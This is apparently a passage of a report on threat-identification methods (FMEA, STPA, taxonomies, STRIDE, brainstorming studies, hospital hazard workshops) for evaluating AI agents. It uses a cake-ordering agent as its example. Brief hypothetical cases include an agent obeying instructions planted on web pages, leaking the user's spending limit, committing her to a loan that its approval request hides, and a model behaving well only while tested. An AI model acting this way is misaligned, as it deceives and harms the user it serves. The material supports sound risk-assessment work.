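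| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity × frequency × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Shows an old copy of the page | The user approves an outdated price | 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 |
| Payment form | Sends the order again after a delay | Two cakes arrive | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 |
| Approval message | Does not reach the user | No cake arrives | 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 |
| Language model | Chooses a cake with nuts | A guest has an allergic reaction | 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 |

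The browser and the payment form are parts in the ordinary sense, since each has a job and an engineer can tell when it has failed. The language model fits less well. It could also misread the date, trust a fake review or mistake pounds for kilograms, and its row could go on for pages. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a power grid. An engineer can draw the generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and calculate how often the lights will go out. Nobody can divide a neural network into smaller parts that allow such a calculation. FMEA therefore suits the equipment around the model better than the model itself.

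STPA users treat safety as a matter of control, in which somebody gives commands, something carries them out, and information comes back. A command that is unsafe in the situation can lead to harm even when nothing fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the method's four steps.

In the first step, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. In the order example, a loss would be the user wasting her money, and a dangerous state would be an order she doesn't know about. The team reverses the dangerous state to get a constraint: the user must know about every order in her name. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for frontier AI in the same way, including one that requires safeguards to always match or exceed what the deployed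 model can actually do.

In the second step, the team draws a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. The user gives the agent instructions and can stop it. The agent sends orders to the shop's website, the website returns pages and receipts, and the agent reports to the user.

In the third, the team goes through the commands and asks of each whether harm could follow if it is absent, given wrongly, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Here are the answers for two commands:

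| | The agent tells the shop: "place the order" | The user tells the agent: "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No cake arrives on Saturday | The wrong cake is in the basket, but the user is asleep |
| Given wrongly | The agent orders the cake although the user has called off the party | The user stops the agent while it is correcting a mistake |
| Mistimed | The agent orders after the price has risen above $80 | The user stops the agent after it has paid but before the receipt arrives |
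| Wrong duration | The agent keeps pressing the button until a receipt appears | The agent stops for an hour and then goes on with the order |

In the fourth step, the team works out how each unsafe command could come about. The mistimed "stop", for example, could happen after the agent has sent the payment. The bakery's website is slow because many people are ordering on Thursday morning, and after ten minutes with no visible progress, the user presses "stop". The agent stops at once, as it should, so it never reads the receipt that arrives a minute later. The user assumes there is no order, buys a cake in a shop on her way home and has two cakes on Saturday. If she had been booking a flight, the same mistake could have cost her several hundred dollars.

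An engineer filling in an FMEA worksheet part by part would miss this threat because no part failed. The "stop" button stopped the agent, the payment form sent one payment, the bakery delivered what it had sold, and the website worked, though slowly. The harm came from the timing of the user's command and what she didn't know when she gave it. The team can test for this threat by delaying the receipt in a fake shop, stopping the agent before it arrives, and counting how often the agent warns the user that the order may have gone through.

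Koessler and Schuett give an aviation example of the same form, taken from the STPA handbook. Wheel-speed signals can briefly drop to zero during normal anti-skid braking, and two brake controllers may then act on incorrect information about what the aircraft is doing.

The questions can be more specific. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses six, with separate ones for a command given in the wrong sequence and for one that ends too soon. It applies them to a system in which language models call other programs, and reports that language models were themselves effective at working through the list. In the cake example, a wrong sequence might be that the agent pays before checking the delivery date.

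General-purpose AI also makes it hard to separate commands from information in an STPA diagram. In an aircraft, a sensor reading informs the pilot but does not act as a command. A language model receives both its instructions and its information as text, so an agent may treat text on a web page as a command when the page should only inform it. This is the planted instruction from the team's first list, and in the diagram it looks like an arrow that has changed direction. A team that knows about the problem can draw the extra arrow, but it cannot be sure that it has drawn all of them, because nobody has a complete account of what a model will treat as a command.

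Koessler and Schuett think STPA is probably more useful for keeping control of an AI system than for giving it the right goals. In one of their examples, a researcher has many conversations with a model, becomes secretly convinced that it is conscious, and gives it access to the internet to "liberate" it. Their main complaint is that STPA is complicated. It takes a long time to learn and apply, there is no standard way to do it, and specialists still dispute what it adds to older techniques.

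### Taxonomies as prompts

A group can also find threats by treating each category in a taxonomy as a question. Koessler and Schuett describe a grid in which Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe by accident. The columns give the technical reason a system pursues the wrong goal, and the rows give the path to disaster, which is either one power-seeking system or several interacting systems. Two of the six cells are empty, which gives a group reason to check whether those combinations are impossible or nobody has thought about them.

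Wisakanto and colleagues have built a whole procedure on this idea. They sort the features of an AI system into capabilities, meaning what it can do; domain knowledge, meaning what it knows about subjects such as computer security; and affordances, meaning what its setting lets it do, such as use the internet or a credit card. A fourth group covers the areas of life where harm would occur. The assessor goes through the features one by one and asks three kinds of question about each:

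1. What would become possible if this feature were as strong as it plausibly could be, and everything else stayed the same?
2. What harm could follow because the system is good at this, and what harm because it is bad at it?
3. What could happen if this feature were combined with another?

In the cake order, one affordance is "the agent can pay". At its strongest, this covers every payment method a shop offers. Many shops offer to split the price into instalments, which is a loan. If the user's card fails, an agent that is good at shopping but bad at finance will find this option and may accept it as just another way to pay. The danger comes from this combination, since a less able agent would have given up when the card failed.

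The assessor then writes the threat as a path with six elements:

1. The feature it starts from: the agent can use any payment option.
2. The hazard next to it: the agent can commit the user to a loan.
3. The steps in between: the bakery declines the card and offers three instalments, the agent accepts, and its request for approval mentions only "$26 today".
4. The way the risk grows: the same thing happens with shoes, a lamp and a train ticket, and the debts add up.
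5. The hazard at the far end: one month, the user cannot pay all the instalments.
6. The area of life where the harm occurs: her finances.

To judge how likely this is, Wisakanto and colleagues have the assessor estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a card fails in 2% of orders, half of the shops then offer instalments, and the agent accepts one in ten of these offers without mentioning the loan. The chance per order is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If users place a million orders a day, about a thousand of those orders will result in a loan the user doesn't know about. The payments industry can supply the first two numbers, so the team needs to test only the third. For risks without any history, the assessor uses broad bands of likelihood, because there isn't enough evidence to support an exact figure.

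Assessors soon have too many combinations to check. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a table for working through the pairs. For larger groups, they advise assessors to collect known and imagined threats instead of trying every combination.

They also say that the individual hazards in their taxonomy are illustrations, and that assessors must add their own. A long, orderly list is easy to mistake for a complete one. Koessler and Schuett expect any taxonomy to miss some risks, and they recommend keeping at least two that divide the subject differently and reviewing them every three or six months. That is a lot of work. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models, for example, had 23 authors. A ready-made collection such as the MIT AI Risk Repository saves some of this work, but its categories may not cover what is new about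 the system being assessed. The procedure of Wisakanto and colleagues was new when they published it, and their workbook was an early version that had only begun its first trials with users.

### What Koessler and Schuett recommended

Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies most strongly of these methods, and also recommend scenario analysis and fishbone diagrams. They encourage companies to use STPA, but advise starting with a bow tie diagram, a simpler drawing that shows an event's causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards in between. They decided against HAZID, SWIFT, HAZOP and FMEA, and give their reasons in an appendix.

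Some of their reasons for leaving out other methods are better than others. They left out HAZID because it needs another technique to supply its content, which is true. They left out HAZOP and FMEA because these traditional hardware techniques may be too simple for catastrophes with many interacting causes, but by their own account the fishbone has the same weakness. They chose the fishbone over SWIFT because it leaves people freer and gives them a picture, but a team that has run out of ideas may prefer a facilitator with a list of guidewords.

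Their choice also depends on their subject. They were looking for ways to assess catastrophes, such as events that kill several million people, and they compared the techniques on paper, using standards, textbooks and conversations with risk managers. A method too simple for assessing the collapse of a government may be good enough for assessing a shopping agent. They expect hardware techniques to become more relevant if AI systems become part of critical infrastructure.

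For new and complex risks, they advise using several techniques on the same question, partly because the results of one can be used in another. For example, the instalment loan came from a taxonomy, and the team could put it at the head of a fishbone diagram and ask why the request for approval did not mention a loan. They also say the people involved must know both the technique and the subject, since a worksheet filled in by people who know neither can create a false sense of security.

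## Laboratory experiments on brainstorming, incomplete lists and threat catalogues

Koessler and Schuett compared their techniques without testing them, but psychologists and software engineers have tested similar ones in controlled experiments. Most participants were students, and their tasks had nothing to do with AI. The experiments still help evaluation teams decide whether to search for threats together or alone, and how far to trust someone else's list.

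### Talking together or working alone

The rules of brainstorming come from Alex Osborn, an advertising executive. Group members should produce as many ideas as they can, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and criticise nothing. In an influential 1957 book, Osborn claimed that under these rules the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

Taylor, Berry and Block tested this claim in 1958. Twelve groups of four men brainstormed together on three problems, and another 48 men worked on the same problems alone. The researchers then randomly sorted the 48 into twelve "nominal groups", whose members never worked together, and pooled each group's ideas, counting repeated ideas once. This makes the comparison fair, because four people will usually have more ideas than one even if they never meet. If four people have ten ideas each and 15 of the 40 are repeats,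 the nominal group has 25 different ideas, and a real group has to produce more than 25 to show that meeting helped. In the experiment, the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 comparisons of interacting groups with nominal groups, whose members work alone and have their ideas pooled. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four found no difference, and all used groups of two, in which nobody waits long to speak. One of the 18 took place in a company, so the loss is not limited to students. In that study, *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963) had 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff of the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company brainstorm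 some problems alone and others in groups of four. In a meta-analysis of such experiments, the loss was larger in larger groups, when an experimenter was in the room, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.

The evidence on quality is less consistent. Nominal groups did better in all six studies that added up the quality of every idea, but having more ideas raises that total. Diehl and Stroebe found no consistent pattern in studies that measured average quality or counted only the good or the original ideas. A later article, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, reports overwhelming evidence that interacting groups also produce fewer good ideas. An evaluation team can be fairly confident that a meeting shortens its list of candidate threats, and somewhat less confident that the list will lack important ones as a result.

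### The wait to speak

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to test three popular explanations for the loss. People in a group might make less effort because nobody counts each person's ideas separately, they might be afraid of looking foolish, or they might lose ideas while somebody else is talking.

In the first experiment, 48 boys aged 15 to 17 from a school in Tübingen had 15 minutes to suggest how Germans and foreign guest workers could get on better. Some worked alone and others in groups of four. The researchers told some of the boys that they would assess each person's ideas, and others that they would assess only the pooled ideas of four people. If low effort explained why groups produced fewer ideas, the difference should have disappeared when the boys expected to be assessed individually. The boys did produce more ideas under that condition, but working in a group still greatly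 reduced the number of ideas.

Fear of being judged was no better an explanation. People working alone had fewer ideas when the researchers made them worry about being judged. But if this fear is what holds groups back, it should affect people in groups and people on their own differently, and the next experiment failed to show that it did. In the fourth experiment, the researchers varied the waiting, which accounted for most of the loss. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992) reports a similar result from 171 students in groups of three. Groups with less waiting had significantly more ideas, while the prospect of outside evaluation made no significant difference.

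Waiting to speak probably reduces the number of ideas a group produces because people forget an idea or decide that it no longer fits, and cannot think of new ones while listening. A shortage of speaking time cannot be the reason, because groups usually run out of ideas well before the session ends. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx studied the effect of waiting by imposing similar delays on individuals working alone at computer terminals.

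Suppose a team holds a workshop on the shopping agent. While a fraud investigator describes what criminals do with stolen cards, a developer thinks of another threat, the button that skips the checkout. She waits her turn, but the investigator's story leads to another one about forged shop fronts. By the time she can speak, the button seems irrelevant, so she doesn't mention it, and the team misses the threat without knowing it.

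If people write or type their ideas at the same time, nobody has to wait. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl found that even the most successful remedies had only raised people in groups to the level they would have reached alone. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, by contrast, lists electronic brainstorming, in which people type their ideas into a shared system, among the techniques that can stimulate new ideas. On either view, a team loses little if everyone writes a list before anyone talks.

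Two of the older experiments that Diehl and Stroebe describe suggest other easy improvements. Harkins and Petty (1982) asked people to think of uses for an object and found that they had more ideas when they believed each group member had a different object. A team could apply this by giving one person the payment step and another the delivery. Collaros and Anderson (1969) told some people that everyone else in their group had experience of such groups. These people had the fewest ideas and reported feeling inhibited. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that they felt superfluous rather than afraid, but in either case a team that puts one junior tester in a group of professors risks losing her ideas.

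According to Stroebe and Diehl, people continue to believe in group discussion because of an "illusion of group effectivity". An evaluation team with this illusion may take a lively discussion as a sign that it has found most of the threats.

The team may also lose original threats when it cuts its list down to those it can test. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) report in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. If evaluators do the same, they will keep the threat of ten identical purchases and drop the threat of a hundred thousand agents emptying the pharmacies, because they have seen the first happen but not the second. The same review reports that people have more original ideas when they explore one category in depth. This finding fits methods that examine a system one step at a time, although it is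 not a test of guidewords.

These experiments also used topics that anyone can have ideas about, such as guest workers or the uses of an object, and the people in a group usually knew much the same things. In a threat workshop, differences in knowledge matter a great deal. In the late cake order, only the baker knew the deadline and only the developer knew that the agent waits for approval. If each had just written a list, neither list would have contained the threat. So a team should still talk after everyone has written something down, and use the conversation to work out how the entries combine.

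### What students missed with STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft developed for finding security threats in software. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat:

| Threat | Meaning | Example for the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for somebody else | A forged website takes orders in the bakery's name |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | An attacker changes the delivery address |
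| Repudiation | Someone can deny what they did | The user denies approving the cake, and there is no record |
| Information disclosure | Someone learns what they should not | A seller gets the agent to reveal the user's spending limit |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | A page with no end keeps the agent busy until the deadline has passed |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they should not have | A seller gains control of the user's email account |

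Analysts first draw a diagram of how data moves between people, programs and storage. They then look up which of six kinds of threat apply to each element. For example, a person outside the system can be spoofed or can repudiate an action, while a program is open to all six. For each match, a reference book provides a tree of specific threats, and the analysts write up the ones they decide apply.

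Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students use STRIDE on a system for publishing a digital newspaper. The students worked in 14 teams over three years of a university course. Experts decided which threats in the reference book applied to the system and marked the reports against them:

| | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
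|---|---|---|
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats that the team missed | 64% | 69% |
| Correct threats per hour of searching | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and five wrong ones, and missed 39. The teams missed almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found. They made most of their mistakes in the repudiation category, apparently because they did not understand it. The third-year teams worked more slowly, possibly because their system had login and access controls and they drew much larger diagrams.

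The students found STRIDE fairly easy. Scandariato and colleagues gathered from a questionnaire and conversations at the final exam that the students did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that spent more hours on the task did not find more threats, but teams that rated the search as harder did. With ten teams, this could have several explanations, one being that a team that finds the search easy has not noticed how much there is to look for.

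The teams did all of this with the list of threats in front of them. A checklist can therefore miss threats either because they aren't on it or because its users overlook them. In the two categories with the most misses, the researchers found no particular threat that the teams kept overlooking. If different teams overlook different threats, pooling their lists should reduce these misses, just as it does in brainstorming. If each team finds 36% of the threats and their misses are unrelated, two teams would together find 1 − 0.64² = 59%, and three would find 74%. Real teams would do somewhat worse, because some threats are hard for everybody to find.

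The study had no group that worked without STRIDE, so it cannot show whether the checklist helped. One hint that it did comes from the third year, when the four teams wrote security requirements both before and after the analysis. Beforehand, they all assumed that users would log in somehow, and none of them mentioned who may delete information. Afterwards, they considered how customers could tell the real site from a fake, when a session should expire, and how to notice someone guessing passwords. But they had also spent many more hours with the system by then, and a second look without STRIDE might have produced some of the same ideas. Scandariato and colleagues present the comparison only as a starting point for a proper experiment.

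The marking could also overlook threats that were not in the reference book, which are the kind an AI team worries about most. A threat counted as correct only if it matched one in the book, so the experts would have had to mark a real danger wrong if the book left it out. If no team thought of that danger, it would not have been counted as missed. The 64% therefore covers only threats listed in the book, and the students probably missed a larger share of all real threats.

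Later research does little to fill this gap. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares analysing a diagram element by element with analysing it interaction by interaction, but counts only correct and incorrect threats, not missed ones. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) credits the students in Scandariato and colleagues' study with "higher rates in precision and recall", but their recall, the share of threats they found, was 36%. A team that relied on this summary could wrongly conclude that STRIDE misses few threats.

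A correct entry may still be too vague to use. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, compared a team that used STRIDE with one that used a variant designed to produce fewer threats. The STRIDE team listed 27 threats and the other team listed 13. None of the threats was wrong, but 15 of the STRIDE team's were too vague to judge, which left it with 12 usable threats to the other team's 13. For an AI team, "the agent may leak data" is too vague because nobody could write a test from it.

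The software security specialist Adam Shostack still prefers structure. In *Focus on high priority threats*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he warns that people without it tend to deal with whatever comes to mind first, and to stop once they have a few threats that look serious. A team that goes through a diagram with STRIDE can expect to find a certain number of threats, so an unusually short list is a warning that it may have missed some. But Shostack also says that STRIDE is very general and may be no better than brainstorming at finding threats specific to language models. The cake with nuts, for example, involved no attack and fits none of STRIDE's six categories.

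### A short catalogue, a long catalogue and none

A catalogue gives a team more detail than a checklist of six words, but also more to read. Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, describes two experiments in which people used catalogues of threats in air traffic control. The participants learned a standard method of security assessment, then had to find threats to a remotely operated control tower and suggest controls against them. The tower's staff no longer work at the airport but watch the runway from a distant building, through cameras and other sensors.

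One catalogue, from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, listed 32 threats in the language of air traffic control and ran to 155 pages. The other was a general computer security catalogue from the German government, with 621 threats and about 2,500 pages. Outside experts marked the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

In the first experiment, 18 master's students worked in nine pairs. Five pairs had the Eurocontrol catalogue and four had the German one. In the second, 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies worked alone. Five had the short catalogue, five had the long one and five had none. The average marks for threats were:

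| Comparison | Size of the groups | Average marks | p-value for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: short or long catalogue | 5 pairs and 4 pairs | 3.33 and 3.08 | 0.24 |
| Security experts: with or without a catalogue | 4 people and 5 people | 4.12 and 2.80 | 0.02 |
| Non-experts with a catalogue, security experts without | 6 people and 5 people | 2.50 and 2.80 | 0.50 |

A p-value of 0.02 means that if catalogues made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about two of every hundred experiments. A high p-value does not show that two groups are the same, since small experiments often miss real differences. Labunets therefore also tested whether the students' results with the two catalogues were equivalent, which she defined as a gap of no more than 0.7 points. The results narrowly missed the usual cutoff of 0.05, with p-values of 0.056 for threats and 0.087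 for controls. They suggest that the students did about equally well with either catalogue, though 0.7 points is a generous margin. The students nevertheless thought the short catalogue was more useful, so users' preference alone is not a good reason to choose a catalogue.

*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) claims that non-experts with catalogues found threats and controls "of the same quality" as security experts without them, but the marks do not support this. One test found no significant difference between the groups, and an equivalence test did not show that they were the same (p = 0.15 for threats and 0.12 for controls). With six people in one group and five in the other, the result is inconclusive. This comparison has the most practical interest because, if the claim held, a company could give an air traffic engineer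 a good catalogue instead of paying for a security specialist.

Even the significant result depends on who is counted as a security expert. The comparison included nine people, which matches Labunets's statement that 60% of the professionals had security knowledge. But the appendix to her dissertation, which lists everyone, marks only seven as having it. By the appendix's labels, the three security experts with a catalogue averaged 4.0 and the four without one averaged 2.9. That gap is still large, but with groups of three and four, the smallest p-value an exact version of the test can give is 2/35, or 0.057, so no gap of any size would be significant at the 5% level. The same labels make the other finding look better, because they raise the average of the non-experts with catalogues from 2.5 to 2.8, close to the 2.9 of the experts without one.

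The groups also differed in work experience. All ten professionals with a catalogue had between two and eight years, while four of the five without one had between 14 and 18. The senior people may have scored lower because they had no catalogue, or because they put less effort into an exercise in a training course.

The experts marked the quality of the threats that students listed, so the marks don't show which threats the students missed. Labunets decided against counting threats because anyone with a catalogue can copy out as many as they like. One pair of students listed 53 threats and averaged a mark of 3.3, while another listed 15 and averaged 3.7. The experts sensibly gave higher marks for threats that were specific to the remote tower.

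The highest marks for threats went to a professional with two years of experience who had the short catalogue. The assessor explained that only this person had listed a threat to air traffic control itself, the loss of separation between aircraft, even though keeping aircraft apart is the main purpose of the job. The other fourteen may have thought it too obvious to write down, or the word "security" may have led them to think about hackers and cameras. An evaluation team that invites domain experts should therefore ask them explicitly about the worst thing that can happen in their work.

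The professionals used the catalogues differently depending on what they knew. Those without security knowledge looked for threats in them and struggled with the long one. A participant without a catalogue saw his neighbours get lost in it and come up with the same two or three items every time. The security experts found both catalogues rather generic and used them to check that they had forgotten nothing. One advised starting from experience and consulting the catalogue afterwards. This seems sensible for AI teams too, since a person who has just read 621 threats may find it hard to think of one that isn't listed. But the advice is an opinion from a group discussion, and the experiment did not compare the two orders.

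### Answer keys and threats nobody has seen

To count missed threats, researchers need a complete list of the right answers. Scandariato and colleagues took theirs from STRIDE's own book. Brainstorming researchers usually count different ideas instead, but then a brilliant idea may count for no more than a silly one. Labunets relied on expert judges, who can recognise a good threat that appears in no book but may also dismiss one because they have never met it. In 2015, for example, a panel of software engineers might well have given a low score to a tester's warning that a program might behave well only while being tested, even though nobody had written it to do so.

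A task with known answers is useful for exposing failure. If students miss two-thirds of the threats in a book they have in front of them, there is no reason to expect people to find every threat outside it. Such a task can also reveal a cause of failure that doesn't depend on the subject. For example, waiting for a turn probably makes people lose ideas about AI agents, as it does with ideas about guest workers.

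An experiment that marks teams against a list of known threats is much worse at showing which method finds more unknown threats. Suppose a team with a catalogue finds 30 of 40 known threats to a shopping agent. A team without one finds 15, plus two that are on nobody's list, and one of those two causes a serious accident a year later. The experiment would give the first team twice the score of the second. The two new threats would count for nothing or as mistakes, depending on how the researchers mark them.

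Researchers could separate how well people search for threats from how well they look them up, which the catalogue experiments mix together. They would remove ten known threats from the catalogue, give the rest to half of the teams and nothing to the other half, and count how many of the missing ten each team finds. If the teams with the catalogue found fewer, the list would have narrowed their search, and if they found more, its examples would have taught them what to look for. The test would still cover only threats that somebody had already thought of, and participants might remember some of them from the news.

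Researchers can measure some properties of a method without an answer key. Shostack suggests asking whether it gives consistent answers, how long it takes and what skills it needs. STRIDE gave inconsistent results when Scandariato and colleagues tested it with students. Three teams with the same training and the same book chose the same part of the newspaper system, and they found 15, 38 and 53 threats.

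## Field comparisons of hazard workshops

The students who tested STRIDE analysed somebody else's system for a university course. Researchers have also compared workshops in which hospital staff looked for risks in their own work. The researchers could sometimes check the results against incident records. These comparisons are small and do not concern AI evaluations, but they give an idea of how much a list of risks depends on who draws it up.

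### Two workshops in one day

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two workshops at a London service for people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients come in regularly for a blood test, and a pharmacist then sets the dose and the date of the next appointment. Too low a dose may lead to a stroke, and too high a dose may cause bleeding.

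Ten staff members took part in two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. None of them had used such methods before. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, answering "what if" questions about each step of the clinic's work. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on Healthcare Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), a medical version of FMEA in which the group also decides which failures deserve further analysis. The same two facilitators ran both workshops on the same day, and both groups used the same diagram, which divided the clinic's work into seven steps.

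| | SWIFT group | HFMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other group's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other group's list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other group's list | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ because one entry sometimes covered two on the other list. In one partial match, the SWIFT group wrote that staff might not know a patient needed transport, while the HFMEA group wrote that staff might not know about a patient's special requirements in general. Even if every partial match counts as a match, fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other.

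The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. The SWIFT group fully identified none of these and missed seven completely, including the risk of losing track of patients who do not come to their appointments.

### How many risks neither group found

Potts and colleagues used the two lists to estimate the total number of risks by capture-recapture, the ecologists' method of counting fish. Their formula, due to Chapman, is a version that works better with small numbers:

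N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of risks on both, and N is the estimated total. If a partial match counts as half, there are 22.5 matches on the SWIFT list and 23 on the HFMEA list, so m is about 22.75, the average of the two. This gives N = 62 × 73 ÷ 23.75 − 1, or about 190. Together the groups found about 61 + 72 − 22.75 ≈ 110 different risks, which leaves about 80 that neither group found.

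The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. The two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first and had to discuss their disagreements. If every partial match counted in full, the estimated total would fall to about 150 risks, with about 46 unfound. If no partial matches counted, the total would rise to about 258, with about 141 unfound.

The estimated total is also too low if some risks are easier to find than others. Suppose a clinic has 200 risks, and a group has an 80% chance of finding each of the 50 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 150 obscure ones. An average group will list 40 obvious risks and 15 obscure ones. Two such groups will have about 33.5 risks in common, nearly all of them obvious, and the formula will give a total of about 90. The clinic would believe that the groups had together found 85% of its risks when they had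 found 38%.

Risks in real hospitals seem to differ in this way. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) collected 579 entries for high-risk failures from studies of radiotherapy. These entries covered about 317 different failures, and six of them, including errors in the prescribed dose, came up at least 15 times each. The warfarin groups agreed most about the blood result, perhaps because a single measurement can go wrong in only a few ways. Each group listed five risks for it, and four of them matched.

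An estimate can also be too high if SWIFT directs people to one kind of risk and HFMEA to another, because their lists will then overlap less than the lists of two independent groups would. Potts and colleagues could not measure this effect, so 190 is a rough estimate.

### What the diagram left out

The estimate also leaves out risks that neither group was likely to name. The diagram covered only work that the service controlled, but investigations of past incidents and interviews with staff had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, for example between the service and their family doctor. Both workshops largely missed these risks and the choice and checking of the device that measures how fast blood clots, which the service's governance board had discussed at length.

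Earlier work had also identified patients' understanding of their treatment as a central safety problem. The HFMEA group raised it but left it off the list because it did not fit the procedure. The group did list one narrow part of the problem, the risk that a patient does not understand a new dose, and gave it its highest rating. But a patient who knows her dose may still not know that another medicine can change its effect. The SWIFT group did not record the problem at all.

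The diagram does not explain every gap. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although obtaining the blood result was one of the seven steps. Staff may have thought these dangers too familiar to mention, like the air traffic professionals who left out loss of separation between aircraft.

Potts and colleagues were less formal in comparing the workshops with the earlier work than in comparing the two lists, and one of the two researchers who made the first comparison had helped lead the incident investigations. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain why a problem as large as communication with family doctors was absent from the workshops. Potts and colleagues advise teams to write down whatever seems out of scope and to review these notes regularly, in case the scope needs to change.

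An AI company could draw the same kind of diagram for its shopping agent, showing the user's request, the website, the payment and the receipt. Suppose the agent makes several small purchases abroad within a minute. The user's bank takes this for fraud and blocks her card, and that evening she cannot pay for her hotel. The agent did what she asked and the bank followed its rules, but the bank's fraud department is not on the diagram, so the team would not find this problem by applying guidewords to the diagram.

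A team could instead start from the harm. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which uses STPA, begins with a table of losses, such as harm to a patient from treatment and damage to the department's reputation. If the shopping team's table began with "the user cannot access her money", somebody might think of the bank. But the team would still have to draw a diagram afterwards, and could forget to include the bank.

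### One method, two teams

Teams that use the same method can also produce different lists. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined the work of two teams from different hospitals in the same National Health Service trust. Both teams had applied ordinary FMEA to the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. The different methods used by the two groups in the warfarin clinic may therefore not explain the difference between their lists.

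That is an overlap of 34%. In the warfarin clinic, where the two teams used different methods, the overlap was 37% of the SWIFT list and 32% of the HFMEA list. Two teams with the same method therefore agreed about as little as two teams with different methods. The comparison is rough, because the topics differed and different researchers decided what matched. The two hospitals may also have had somewhat different risks. Still, different participants seem to be enough to produce very different lists.

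The antibiotic teams agreed on the main steps of the process. A researcher who followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks observed the same steps, so the teams knew how the work was done but differed in what they thought could go wrong.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant reports, 13 described failures that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine concerned doses that patients never received, the most frequently reported kind of failure, which neither team had listed. A second team therefore adds many new entries, but it can miss the same common kind of failure as the first. Capture-recapture cannot reveal such an omission, because it uses only failures that at least one team found.

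Incident reports are a poor standard for judging the teams' lists, though, because staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, describe a study of 211 operations in which observers recorded 65 irregularities per 100 operations. Staff reported seven per 100 on handwritten cards and one per 100 in the electronic system. Missed doses may be the most common problem in the antibiotic reports partly because they are easy to notice on a patient's chart. But a failure that staff had reported seven times belonged on the teams' lists, and anyone with access to the reports could have added it in a few minutes.

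The FMEA scores were no more reliable than the lists. The two antibiotic teams scored their shared failures differently, and Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores, because a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. In their example, a failure with severity 3, frequency 8 and difficulty of detection 8 scores 192, and so does one with severity 8, frequency 3 and the same difficulty of detection. Raising each severity by one point increases the first score to 256 but the second only to 216. An AI team that tests the ten failures with the highest scores may therefore be choosing them because of how multiplication affects the ranking.

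### FMEA and STPA in radiotherapy

Supporters of STPA expect it to uncover more hazards than FMEA, because analysts using it also look for harm that occurs when no part has failed. Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of hazard analysis in radiotherapy, of which 54 used FMEA or a closely related method and six used STPA. They had hoped to compare the results, but the studies overlapped too little.

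Counting entries does not help much in comparing workshops. One FMEA of radiosurgery, which aims precise beams of radiation at a small target, listed 116 failures and another listed 409. Analysts who divide a procedure into smaller steps will get a longer list even if they find no new danger. Studies using STPA listed between 18 and 144 unsafe commands, which are not the same as failures.

Only one study in the review, *Application of systems and control theory-based hazard analysis to radiation oncology* by Pawlicki, Brown and colleagues, used both methods. Its FMEA listed 132 failures, while its STPA identified 83 unsafe commands and 472 scenarios that could lead to them. One failure can come about in several ways, so these counts do not mean that STPA found more than three times as many dangers.

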